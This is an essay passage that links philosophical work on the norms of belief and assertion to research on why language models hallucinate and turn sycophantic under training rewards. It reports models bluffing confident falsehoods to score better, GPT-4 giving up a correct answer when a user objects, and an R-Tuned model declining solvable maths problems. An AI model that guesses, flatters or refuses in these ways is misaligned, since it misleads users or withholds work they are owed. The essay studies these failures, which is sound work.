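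Joyce and Weatherson also reject Berker's principle itself, and use Bojan's patchy evidence against it. If Bojan changes his credences from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5, one of them will become less accurate. If it rains, for example, he will have become more confident that it won't. Berker's principle would let him refuse to make one credence less accurate for the sake of total accuracy, yet the advice to change them seems sound. Berker might reply that rain and no rain are two answers to one question, while the child on the grass and the children in the summerhouse are separate matters. That distinction is reasonable, but he would have to restate his principle in terms of questions instead of propositions.

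### Judging the act and judging the belief

Konek and Levinstein accept that Emily would gain accuracy by making the trade, but still think she would be irrational. They use an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", that mistake is in her record. Actions are good when they change the world to match what we want, and beliefs are good when they match the world as it is.

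Emily could make herself deny that the child is there, and if all she wants is accuracy, doing so would succeed. But she would then know that her credences were inaccurate and that certainty about all eleven children would fit the facts better, even though the ten in the summerhouse might not come out if she switched to it. Konek and Levinstein hold that epistemic rationality concerns how well a person's credences fit the world, not how much accuracy she gains by adopting them.

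Evidentialists say much the same about the aliens' pill, but Konek and Levinstein reach their verdict while still treating accuracy as the basic intellectual good. Joyce and Weatherson similarly distinguish accurate credences from credences that cause accuracy, and say they have no interest in defending anyone who would accept inaccurate beliefs now in exchange for more accurate ones later. They doubt that "consequentialism" is a good name for a view on which a belief's consequences matter so little.

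Carr thinks that ignoring those consequences has a drawback. If we judge credences by how accurate they would be if we had them, it is clear what it means for belief to aim at the truth, but the yoga student should then ignore conditionalisation and become certain. If we leave out the effects of her credence, she can keep it at 0.5. But she could have had a perfectly accurate credence, so we can no longer justify staying at 0.5 as the way to get to the truth. Carr prefers to leave out the effects, and concludes that the resulting rules need some other justification.

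Konek and Levinstein try to provide it with their distinction between acts and states. An evidentialist could also appeal to Singh's view that truth makes a belief correct, as danger makes fear correct, and deny that true beliefs are goods to accumulate. The evidentialist then has no reason to trade one belief for another, but can't say that we should follow the evidence because doing so brings us more truth. Rinard can say that we should follow it because doing so is usually useful, but she would then have to accept that the scientist may be an exception who should believe in God if he can.

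## Asserting for a reward

The scientist who needs a grant has to believe in God only because he can't lie convincingly. A better liar could tell the review board that he believed and remain an atheist. Assertion is voluntary, so the money could lead him directly to say it, and he could stop saying it as soon as the organisation withdrew the grant. A reward for asserting something therefore passes the tests that Shah and Kelly use to argue that a reward for believing is not a reason to believe.

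An assertion can be improper as an assertion but still right to make, all things considered. Turri, in *The test of truth*, compares asking whether an assertion is proper to asking whether a chess move is legal. If someone will torture you unless you move your rook diagonally, you should do it, but the rules of chess still forbid it. Likewise, you should say "2+2=5" if that is all the demon wants, even though it is not a proper thing to assert. According to Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion*, all parties to the debate agree that a speaker may violate the norms of assertion when a life is at stake. So a reward can justify breaking the norm of assertion without changing the norm.

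### What a speaker needs

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge is the norm of assertion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives his rule as "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p". Suppose the organisers of a lottery with a million tickets have drawn the winner but not announced it, and a friend who has heard nothing about the result tells you flatly that your ticket lost. She is almost certainly right, but you could fairly complain when you found out that the odds were her only evidence. Williamson explains the complaint by saying that she didn't know your ticket had lost.

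His other main argument concerns sentences such as "It's raining, but I don't know that it is". This sounds inconsistent, although it could easily be true. Turri explains how the knowledge norm accounts for it:

1. To assert the sentence properly, you would have to know both halves.
2. If you know the first half, the second half is false.
3. Nobody can know something false, so you can't know both halves.
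4. So you can never properly assert the sentence.

Ordinary conversation also fits the knowledge norm. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion, and a speaker can't dismiss the question by pointing out that she never claimed to know. She can say "I think so" instead, but that is a weaker claim.

Matthew Weiner thinks that an assertion only has to be true. An experienced naval captain might tell his officers that the enemy will wait until nightfall to attack. He can't know this, but he seems entitled to say it. Weiner can explain the lottery case too, because someone who says flatly that your ticket lost gives the misleading impression that she has heard the result. The truth norm allows lucky guesses, so its defenders have to say that a guesser is at fault for risking a falsehood, even when her guess is true.

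Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey hold that a speaker needs only good grounds for what she asserts, since we don't usually criticise people whose evidence happened to mislead them. In *Norms of Assertion* (2007), Lackey also argues that a speaker need not believe what she asserts. In her best-known example, Stella, a devout Christian schoolteacher, rejects evolution because of her faith. But she recognises that the evidence supports it and thinks a teacher has a duty to present what the evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't believe this, and therefore doesn't know it, but she seems to have done nothing wrong.

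Some defenders of the knowledge norm reply that Stella breaks it for a good practical reason. They compare her to the person in Williamson's example who shouts "That's your train!" without knowing that it is, because her friend will miss the train if she stops to check. But only the hurry excuses the risk that person takes, and Stella is in no hurry. Her pupils also get a well-supported claim whether or not she believes it. Another reply is that Stella *accepts* the theory, as Soter's lawyer accepts her client's innocence, and that acceptance is enough to satisfy the knowledge norm. This describes her better, but it gives up the usual assumption that knowing something involves believing it.

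Stella's case also shows that a reward need not make an assertion improper. Her school pays her to teach biology, so her salary may be one of her reasons for saying something she doesn't believe, and few people would object. A salesman who correctly tells a customer that a car is safe may have crash tests to support him, but suppose he wants the commission and would have said the same whatever they showed. Lackey's norm explains the difference between the two cases, because it requires a speaker to assert something at least partly *because* it is reasonable to believe. Stella would have taught something else if the evidence had been different, so her students can rely on her in a way that the salesman's customer can't rely on him.

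### What ordinary speakers accept

All sides appeal to what competent speakers find acceptable, and several philosophers have tested what those speakers accept. In one of Turri's stories, Maria keeps a detailed and extremely accurate inventory of her many watches. A guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Some participants learn that the inventory is right, and others that it is wrong in this rare case. In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri repeated the experiment with 210 people. Maria's evidence was the same in both versions, but 93% said she should tell the guest she had the watch when she did have it, and only 19% said so when she didn't.

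In *The norm of assertion*, Kneer got very different answers with other stories. In one, June reads the time from a station clock, not knowing that it has stopped, and tells a friend. In another, Jill has driven an American car for years, so Bob says that she drives one, but she has just replaced it. The table shows the share of participants who approved of each claim when it was true and when it was false. In the stories about June and Bob, the true claims were true only by luck, as when the stopped clock happened to show the right time.

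| Story and question | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Watch: should Maria say it? | 93% | 19% |
| Clock: should June say it? | 95% | 65% |
| Clock: is it appropriate or permitted for June to say it? | 93% | 85% |
| Car: should Bob say it? | 100% | 65% |
| Car: is it appropriate for Bob to say it? | 97% | 90% |

The lucky truths count against the knowledge norm, since only about a third of Kneer's participants thought June or Bob knew, yet nearly all approved of the claim. The false claims count against the truth norm. Turri answers that later studies found a flaw in Kneer's design, and that people are reluctant to say that a blameless person has broken a rule. Turri's example in *Objections and Replies* is Brenda, who enters a baking contest that allows only natural sugar. Because of a mix-up at the factory, her packet of "natural sugar" contains an artificial sweetener. About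 half of participants denied that Brenda broke the rules, but nearly everyone agreed that she broke them *unintentionally*. Perhaps people who call June's claim appropriate are excusing her in the same way, though it is harder to explain why most of them said she *should* make it.

The word "should" is also ambiguous. In *Should I say that?*, Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) found that most people take "what she should say" to mean what it is in her interest to say. When Marsili and Wiegmann took steps to prevent this reading, answers overwhelmingly favoured norms that don't require truth. In one of Turri's studies, participants rated the morality, rationality, politeness and legality of an assertion, and its truth still best predicted whether they thought the speaker should make it. But participants knew that the watch was missing, and Maria did not. "She should say she has it" may be false given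 the facts and true given her evidence, like "You should drink it" when the barman has handed you petrol without your knowing. When people were asked to suggest what Maria should say when the inventory was wrong, they most often answered that she "probably" has one. That suggests they were looking for the best thing for her to say, given facts she didn't have, and not for a rule she might have broken.

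The question of rewards doesn't depend on who is right about Maria, because it concerns people who speak without good evidence, and the results for them are much clearer. Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, told participants about Carlos. A woman at an airport asks him which gate the Paris flight leaves from, and he says gate 24. Between 96% and 99% of participants in each country approved of his answer when he had found the flight on the departure list, but only 12% of Americans, 7% of Germans and 2% of Japanese approved when he was going on a hunch. Most participants thought that he believed his hunch, so sincerity was not enough to win their approval.

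### Lies, bluffs, advocacy and bullshit

Whether a reward excuses a groundless assertion depends a good deal on what the listener has been led to expect. Suppose an estate agent will earn $5,000 if you buy a house, and she tells you that the basement stays dry in winter. If she thinks it floods, she is lying, because she wants you to take her word for something she believes is false. Saving a life might justify a lie, but a commission doesn't, because she would gain the money by leaving you with a basement that floods.

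Now suppose she has no idea whether the basement floods and doesn't care. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit in his essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead you away from it, whereas a bullshitter says whatever suits her purpose. What she says may even be true. But you expect her to have some grounds, and you might skip the survey because of what she said. If one basement in four floods and repairs cost $20,000, you have taken on an expected loss of

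1/4 × $20,000 = $5,000

without knowing it. The agent's own calculation, if she considers only her commission, doesn't include that figure. In this respect a reward for asserting differs from a pill that makes you believe a die will land on six, where you bear most of the cost yourself if you are wrong.

Any reward that depends only on what someone says, and not on whether it is true, encourages bullshit. It gives the speaker no reason to find out the truth, and checking takes time and might make her reluctant to say what earns the reward. Frankfurt considered bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying. He may be right about its effect on a person's habits, but a house buyer would probably still prefer an agent who says the basement is dry without checking to one who says so knowing that it floods, because the first agent might be right.

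Bluffing is different because the other side expects it. Suppose you tell the seller's agent that you can't go above $300,000, when you would pay $320,000 if you had to. You know this is false, but an experienced negotiator will treat it as an opening move. In poker, players agree in advance to rules that allow bluffing, and everyone has the same opportunity to do it. The prize is then a good reason to bluff, and the loser loses only money he agreed to risk. This excuse is weaker when only one side knows the convention. A first-time buyer may believe the agent when she says that somebody else has offered more, and pay thousands of dollars extra to beat an offer that doesn't exist.

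An advocate argues for a side openly. A jury knows that a defence lawyer is paid by her client and that a prosecutor will answer her, so it expects her to present the best case for the defendant, not her private opinion. Her fee is therefore an acceptable reason to keep her doubts to herself. It doesn't excuse misreporting what a witness said, since the jury relies on her to get that right. If only one side can afford a good lawyer, much of the harm falls on the other side, even when nobody says anything false.

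Advocacy is no longer excusable when the audience doesn't know it is advocacy. Suppose a doctor praises a drug on television without mentioning that the manufacturer has paid him to. Viewers will take this as his medical opinion, although he may have left out everything that counts against the drug. Even if everything he says is true and well supported, he has misled them by not disclosing that he is a paid advocate.

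### When speakers persuade themselves

These distinctions assume that a speaker's beliefs stay the same while she earns her reward, but several experiments suggest that such beliefs often change. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 people an intelligence test and ranked each against three others. They told half that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face interviews, that they had finished in the top two of their group of four. Before any interviews, all participants privately estimated the probability that they had finished in the top two, and were paid in a way that rewarded honest estimates.

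Those who expected to persuade someone gave an average of 62.0%, and the others 57.8%. Since only two people in each group of four can finish in the top two, both averages should have been about 50%. The difference of 4.2 percentage points was only just statistically significant, and without one unusually modest person in the comparison group it was not significant at the usual 5% level. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

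Schwardmann and van der Weele then tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a coloured ball that indicated whether they had finished in the top two, but the signal was wrong a quarter of the time. Some contestants therefore became more confident than others purely by luck. Each percentage point of extra confidence raised the employers' estimate of the contestant's chances by about a third of a point. The effect remained after controlling for the probability the contestant stated aloud, so employers apparently also responded to the contestant's manner. This fits the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves to deceive others better.

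People may be unusually willing to fool themselves about a test score, because a good one is flattering. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Before speaking, the debaters estimated how likely it was that certain factual claims, each helpful to one side, were true. One claim was that more than 35% of British people in a survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Each answer could win a prize, with a probability of 1 minus the squared error. This is a proper scoring rule, so it rewarded honest answers.

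At the start of the tournament, debaters on the two sides gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side was more inclined to believe the facts that suited it, and the gap between them was 7.2 percentage points. The sides also differed by 5.9 points in how likely they thought it was that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the other debates. Hearing the opposing arguments for an hour did not significantly reduce either gap. By the next day, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% of its size straight after the debates.

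Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. Adjudicators, who had no side to argue, had about a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65% for debaters. Having a side to argue therefore cost a debater about €2 on average when the prize was €50. More experienced debaters were less than half as biased about the facts as less experienced ones, but just as biased about which side would win.

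The effects were moderate, about a quarter of a standard deviation for both facts and confidence. Averaged over these and a third measure, donations to charities connected with the motion, the effects were about a fifth as large as the average effect in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. In one of those studies, advisers who earned a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students who received $1 rated the task 1.8 points higher than students who received nothing, while those who received $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. A common explanation is that students who received $20 had an obvious reason to say something false, while those who received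 only $1 found it easier to decide that they had meant it. If so, a larger reward for saying something can have less effect on whether the speaker believes it.

None of this shows that a reward can be a person's basis for a belief. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters put more effort into finding arguments for their own side, and apparently failed to allow for this when judging the facts. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) similarly found that people who expected to persuade others looked for feedback in ways more likely to bring good news. An evidentialist can say that these people based their beliefs on a biased selection of evidence. The debaters also kept their beliefs after the debate, when there was nothing left to win, so by Kelly's test the wish to win was not the basis of those beliefs.

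### What a listener can rely on

Someone can therefore consistently accept that rewards are reasons to assert things and deny that they are reasons to believe them, because the evidentialist's arguments depend on how people form beliefs and don't apply to saying a sentence aloud. A pragmatist may think that your own benefit can be a reason for you to believe something, but even she has no reason to think that a speaker's fee is a reason for the *listener* to believe it. The listener has to ask how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing if it were false.

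Suppose half of all used cars of a certain model have a fault, and a mechanic inspects one and tells you that it is sound. If she says this of every sound car and of one faulty car in ten, the probability that she is right is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

If the seller pays her to say it whatever she finds, she will say it of every car. The probability then stays at 50%, and by Harman's definition her statement is no evidence at all. If you think there is an even chance that the seller has paid her, you should expect her to call 55% of faulty cars sound, and the probability is

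0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55) ≈ 65%

Other people's paid assertions also harm an honest mechanic, because they give her customers less reason to believe her. Clifford feared that people would become credulous, but paid assertion can also leave them unable to trust those who deserve it.

When somebody asserts something without any sign that she is bluffing or arguing a side, you are entitled to expect that she has good grounds for it. If she stands to gain by your believing her, you are also entitled to know that, because it affects how much you can rely on her word. Asking whether she believes it may not help much. A debater who has spent 15 minutes preparing her case could honestly say yes, and her sincerity might make her more convincing without making her any more likely to be right. It is better to ask how she knows and whether she looked for evidence against it.

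## Training rewards that favour confident answers

Few people approved of Carlos sending a passenger to gate 24 on a hunch. But on many exams it makes sense to write down a hunch, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers score language models the same way, and that this helps explain why the models so often produce falsehoods instead of "I don't know".

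Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If your chance of being right is *c*, guessing has an expected score of *c*, compared with 0 for abstaining. So guessing never lowers your expected score, and raises it whenever you have any chance of being right.

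Imagine a test of 100 questions. A model knows the answers to 60, and its best guess at each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. Its expected scores are

Guessing: 60 + (40 × 0.25) = 70

Abstaining: 60

Guessing also produces 30 false statements, but a leaderboard that lists only the percentage of right answers doesn't show them. The model that guesses will rank above one that has the same knowledge but never guesses.

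Kalai and colleagues recommend instructing the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. By the same reasoning as in the earlier example of the books, a guess is then worth making only if its chance of being right is above *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the paper gives it as 2, apparently by mistake), and the expected scores become

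Guessing: 60 + 10 − (30 × 3) = −20

Abstaining: 60

Some human exams, such as India's JEE, already deduct marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues think the instructions should state the confidence threshold, *t*, because the best policy depends on it. A guess with a 60% chance of being right is worth making if *t* is 0.5 but not if *t* is 0.9, and a model can't determine which value applies unless the instructions give it.

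### What the best-known tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include SWE-bench, in which models repair faults in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects. In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" might be judged unhelpful and earn only 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with some factual errors earns 5 or 6.

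The survey dates from mid-2025 and covers only prominent tests. Some less prominent ones accept "I don't know" as an answer. The survey also doesn't by itself establish the conclusion about training, because benchmarks don't change a model's parameters. Developers could reward abstention in training and accept a lower place on the leaderboards.

The argument is more direct when developers use right-or-wrong scoring as the training reward itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard way to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

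### Errors that grading does not explain

Models would make mistakes even if nobody graded them. In pretraining, before any of these rewards, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues offer a separate account of why this produces errors, even if the text contains none.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A person's name usually doesn't indicate when they were born, so a model can learn a birthday only from text that mentions it. But the model also learns that a date normally follows the words "was born on", so it may supply one for a person it has little information about. Kalai and colleagues show that anyone could use such a model to sort valid statements from invalid ones, and that its error rate in producing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting them. They also derive a rule of thumb for patternless facts: if 20% of the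 birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The pretraining account explains where many falsehoods come from, and the exam argument explains why later training doesn't replace them with "I don't know". You could accept either without the other.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, treat grading as only one of four sources of hallucination, along with the limits of computation, faults in the training text, and the randomness that makes a model's writing varied. They argue that the limits of computation make hallucination inevitable. In outline, they list every possible model and every possible question, then define the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second about the second, and so on, which leaves every model wrong about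 something.

This proof counts any response other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues had already answered similar claims by pointing out that a program could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would be a poor assistant, but it would never hallucinate. The proof shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but it doesn't show that a model must give a false answer instead of replying "I don't know".

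Faults in the training text are a more serious problem for attempts to cure hallucination by changing the grading. A penalty for errors discourages answers to which the model assigns a low probability. If a model has learned a popular misconception from thousands of web pages, it may give the false answer a probability of 95%, and answering would then have a higher expected score than abstaining, even with a penalty of 9. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) call explanations of hallucination based on training and scoring, computation, and human feedback complementary, which seems right.

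### Raters who prefer assurance

In preference training, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its score as the training reward. Someone who doesn't know when Kalai was born may prefer an answer with a definite date to one that admits ignorance. A reward model fitted to many such choices will give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are true.

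Penalising errors is not enough to prevent this, because raters have to notice the errors first. Suppose an answer that looks right earns 1, an obvious mistake earns −3, and "I don't know" earns 0, but raters spot only one wrong answer in five. A guess with a 25% chance of being right then has an expected reward of

0.25 + 0.75 × ((0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × −3)) = 0.40

So guessing is better than abstaining, although the nominal penalty is the one that was supposed to deter any guess below 75%.

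The best-known early evidence that later training can harm calibration is a plot for GPT-4 that OpenAI published in 2023 and that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that the model assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were correct. Afterwards they matched less well. The plot does not show which part of the training caused the change, and it does not measure how confident the model's wording was.

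A 2024 study by Leng and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause. It found that standard reward models give high scores to answers that express high confidence, according to *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025). Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, both of which reward confidence when an answer is right and doubt when it is wrong.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues later included both methods in a comparison on trivia questions. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is perfect. The two corrected models had gaps of 0.33 and 0.36, while a model that was only asked to state its confidence had a gap of 0.35. In that test, removing the reward model's bias did not produce well-calibrated answers.

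However, preference training doesn't always lead to more false answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a standard form of it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using questions from the CRAG benchmark. The share of wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 35.3% on other CRAG questions, but rose on three benchmarks that the training had not covered, in one case from 64.7% to 77.8%. With a similar model, Qwen2.5 7B, the average share of wrong answers across all four benchmarks hardly changed.

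Confident wording also affects readers. Müller and colleagues describe research in which a model's help made people better at checking claims, but worse when the model was convincingly wrong. Raters' preference for answers that agree with them is a related but separate problem, because a model can agree hesitantly or disagree confidently.

### Rewards for abstaining

If the reward encourages guessing, an obvious remedy is to change it. Wei and colleagues did this with a widely used training method that generates several responses to each question and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average.

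Suppose a group of responses contains one "I don't know" and one wrong answer. If both score −1, neither is above average, so training favours neither. If the group also contains a right answer, training makes that answer more likely and the other two less likely. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore sometimes makes abstaining less likely and never makes it more likely. Wei and colleagues raised the score for abstaining to 0, so that it scores higher than a wrong answer (still −1) but lower than a right one (still 1).

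The table shows average results on the four benchmarks when the models had no documents to consult.

| Model and training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Reward with 0 for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before this training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
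| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Reward with 0 for abstaining | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

This is good evidence for the exam argument as an account of training. The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention in both models, and it increased both right and wrong answers. With the other reward, about 60% of the answers Llama gave were right, up from 38% before. But that reward also removed some correct answers along with the guesses. Llama's share of right answers was 5.7 percentage points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, and Qwen's was 10 points lower.

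Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, and concluded that it made the model abstain too much. With documents to consult, Llama's abstentions on CRAG rose from 24.0% to 33.7%, its wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, and its right answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%. More abstention is to be expected, because the reward raises the confidence needed to answer from 50% to 75%. Whether it is too much depends on how bad errors are. The model with no reward for abstaining scores higher if each error cancels one right answer (37.2 to 34.7), but the more cautious model scores higher if each error cancels three (3.1 to −1.6).

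Other refusals are harder to defend. An older method called R-Tuning trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it fails to answer correctly. In Wei and colleagues' version, these were questions the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. After that training, the model declined to answer 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, although it had originally solved 83.0% of the set. The model trained with Wei and colleagues' own reward solved 84.6%.

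A fixed score for abstaining can also teach a model to abstain too often early in training, when it gets many questions wrong. According to *KARL* (2026), most of the groups of responses that affect abstention at that stage contain only wrong answers and "I don't know", so training keeps making the model more likely to abstain. Once every response to a question is an abstention, they all score the same, and the model stops learning from that question. *KARL* therefore adjusts the reward according to which questions the model can currently answer. *TIAR* (2026) also adapts to the difficulty of each question, so developers don't have to specify how much risk is acceptable.

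### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and silence, a model can give its best answer and say how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues reward it for doing both well. If *q* is the confidence it states, and *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*C* − (*q* − *C*)²

The second part is the squared-error rule for forecasts of rain, so a model earns most by stating the true chance that its answer is right. If that chance is *p* and the model states it, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), and the expected reward is

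*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

This increases with *p*, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right. Without the first part, it could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and claiming no confidence in it.

Some proper scoring rules still have that problem. If a logarithmic penalty, which is also proper, replaces the squared error, an honest answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0.

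Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other benchmarks.

| Training reward | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other benchmarks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
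| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, with squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer. The error had been even larger before training, when the model was wrong more often. So the reward preserved the model's existing overconfidence, and it made calibration worse on the other benchmarks.

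A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time could achieve a perfect 0 by stating "62%" after every answer. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where chance is 50%. The figure was 50% with the right-or-wrong reward and 69% with the squared-error term, so the stated confidence had become informative, though far from reliable.

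The improvement lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the questions the model trained for. Answers became longer because the model wrote out an analysis of its own uncertainty. Telling the same model to skip the analysis cut the length by more than half, and the calibration error was still only 0.09. In a separate experiment on mathematics, a variant that was first trained on examples of such analysis was better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. Even the best versions sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that could not both be right.

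Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the logarithmic rule, and avoid its drawback by fixing the answer before the model states its confidence. Training then affects only the confidence, so the model gains nothing by deliberately answering wrongly. They report much better calibration with Llama 3 8B, including on kinds of question it was not trained on. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) bases the target for stated uncertainty on entropy, a measure of how widely a model's probability is spread, whereas the squared-error reward uses only whether each answer was right.

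### Current models and current grading

The main experiments with these rewards used models with seven or eight billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The most useful measurements of the commercial models come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models are told that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining counts as 0 and a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

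In the first results Artificial Analysis (2025) published for its benchmark, xAI's Grok 4 gave the most right answers. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not get right. Its rate was 28%, less than a third of the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These companies were competing on much the same leaderboards, so leaderboard scoring can't fully explain how often a model bluffs.

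By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third on the main score, with 20 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 43, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 44, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. The table gives the results for four models at their highest reasoning settings. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the main score. Both figures are rounded, so small differences may mean nothing.

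| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |

The three Claude models were right more often than GPT-5.5 and wrong much less often. But even Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on almost three quarters of the questions it did not get right. If each error lost 3 points instead of 1, all four models would score below 0, worse than a model that abstained on every question. That comparison is a little unfair, since the models had not been told to answer only if they were 75% sure, and they might have abstained more if they had been.

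A low hallucination rate is not enough on its own, either, because a program that refused every question would achieve 0%. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists is 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed, so scores from before and after the revision are not comparable.

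Grading has therefore only partly changed. *AA-Omniscience* penalises errors and warns models against them, but doesn't give them a numerical threshold. It is also an additional test, and Kalai and colleagues argued that additional tests would not be enough while the established ones still rewarded guessing. Artificial Analysis itself still publishes a separate ranking by accuracy, which doesn't penalise wrong answers.

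## Training rewards that favour agreement with the user

A penalty for wrong answers may discourage a model from guessing, but it doesn't ensure that the model keeps a right answer when a user objects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 correctly says that China produced the most rice in 2020. When the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model apologises and changes its answer to India.

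The user gave no reason for his doubt. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the evidence doesn't support it.

### From raters' choices to a model's answers

Suppose a user writes that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and a model could either agree or correct him. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how preference training affects which it does. With some invented figures, the steps are:

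1. People compare the two answers. Some prefer the one that agrees with the user, perhaps because it seems more supportive or because they share his mistake. Say 60% do.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices. In the usual method, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Here agreeing scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.
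3. Training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, but also penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*^(*β* × score), where *β* measures how hard the training pushes.

In this example, each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. If the model agreed 30% of the time before training, it will agree 39% of the time when *β* is 1, 76% when *β* is 5, and 96% when *β* is 10. A modest majority of raters can therefore produce a model that almost always agrees. But if 40% of raters had preferred the agreeing answer, the same training with a *β* of 5 would have reduced agreement from 30% to about 5%.

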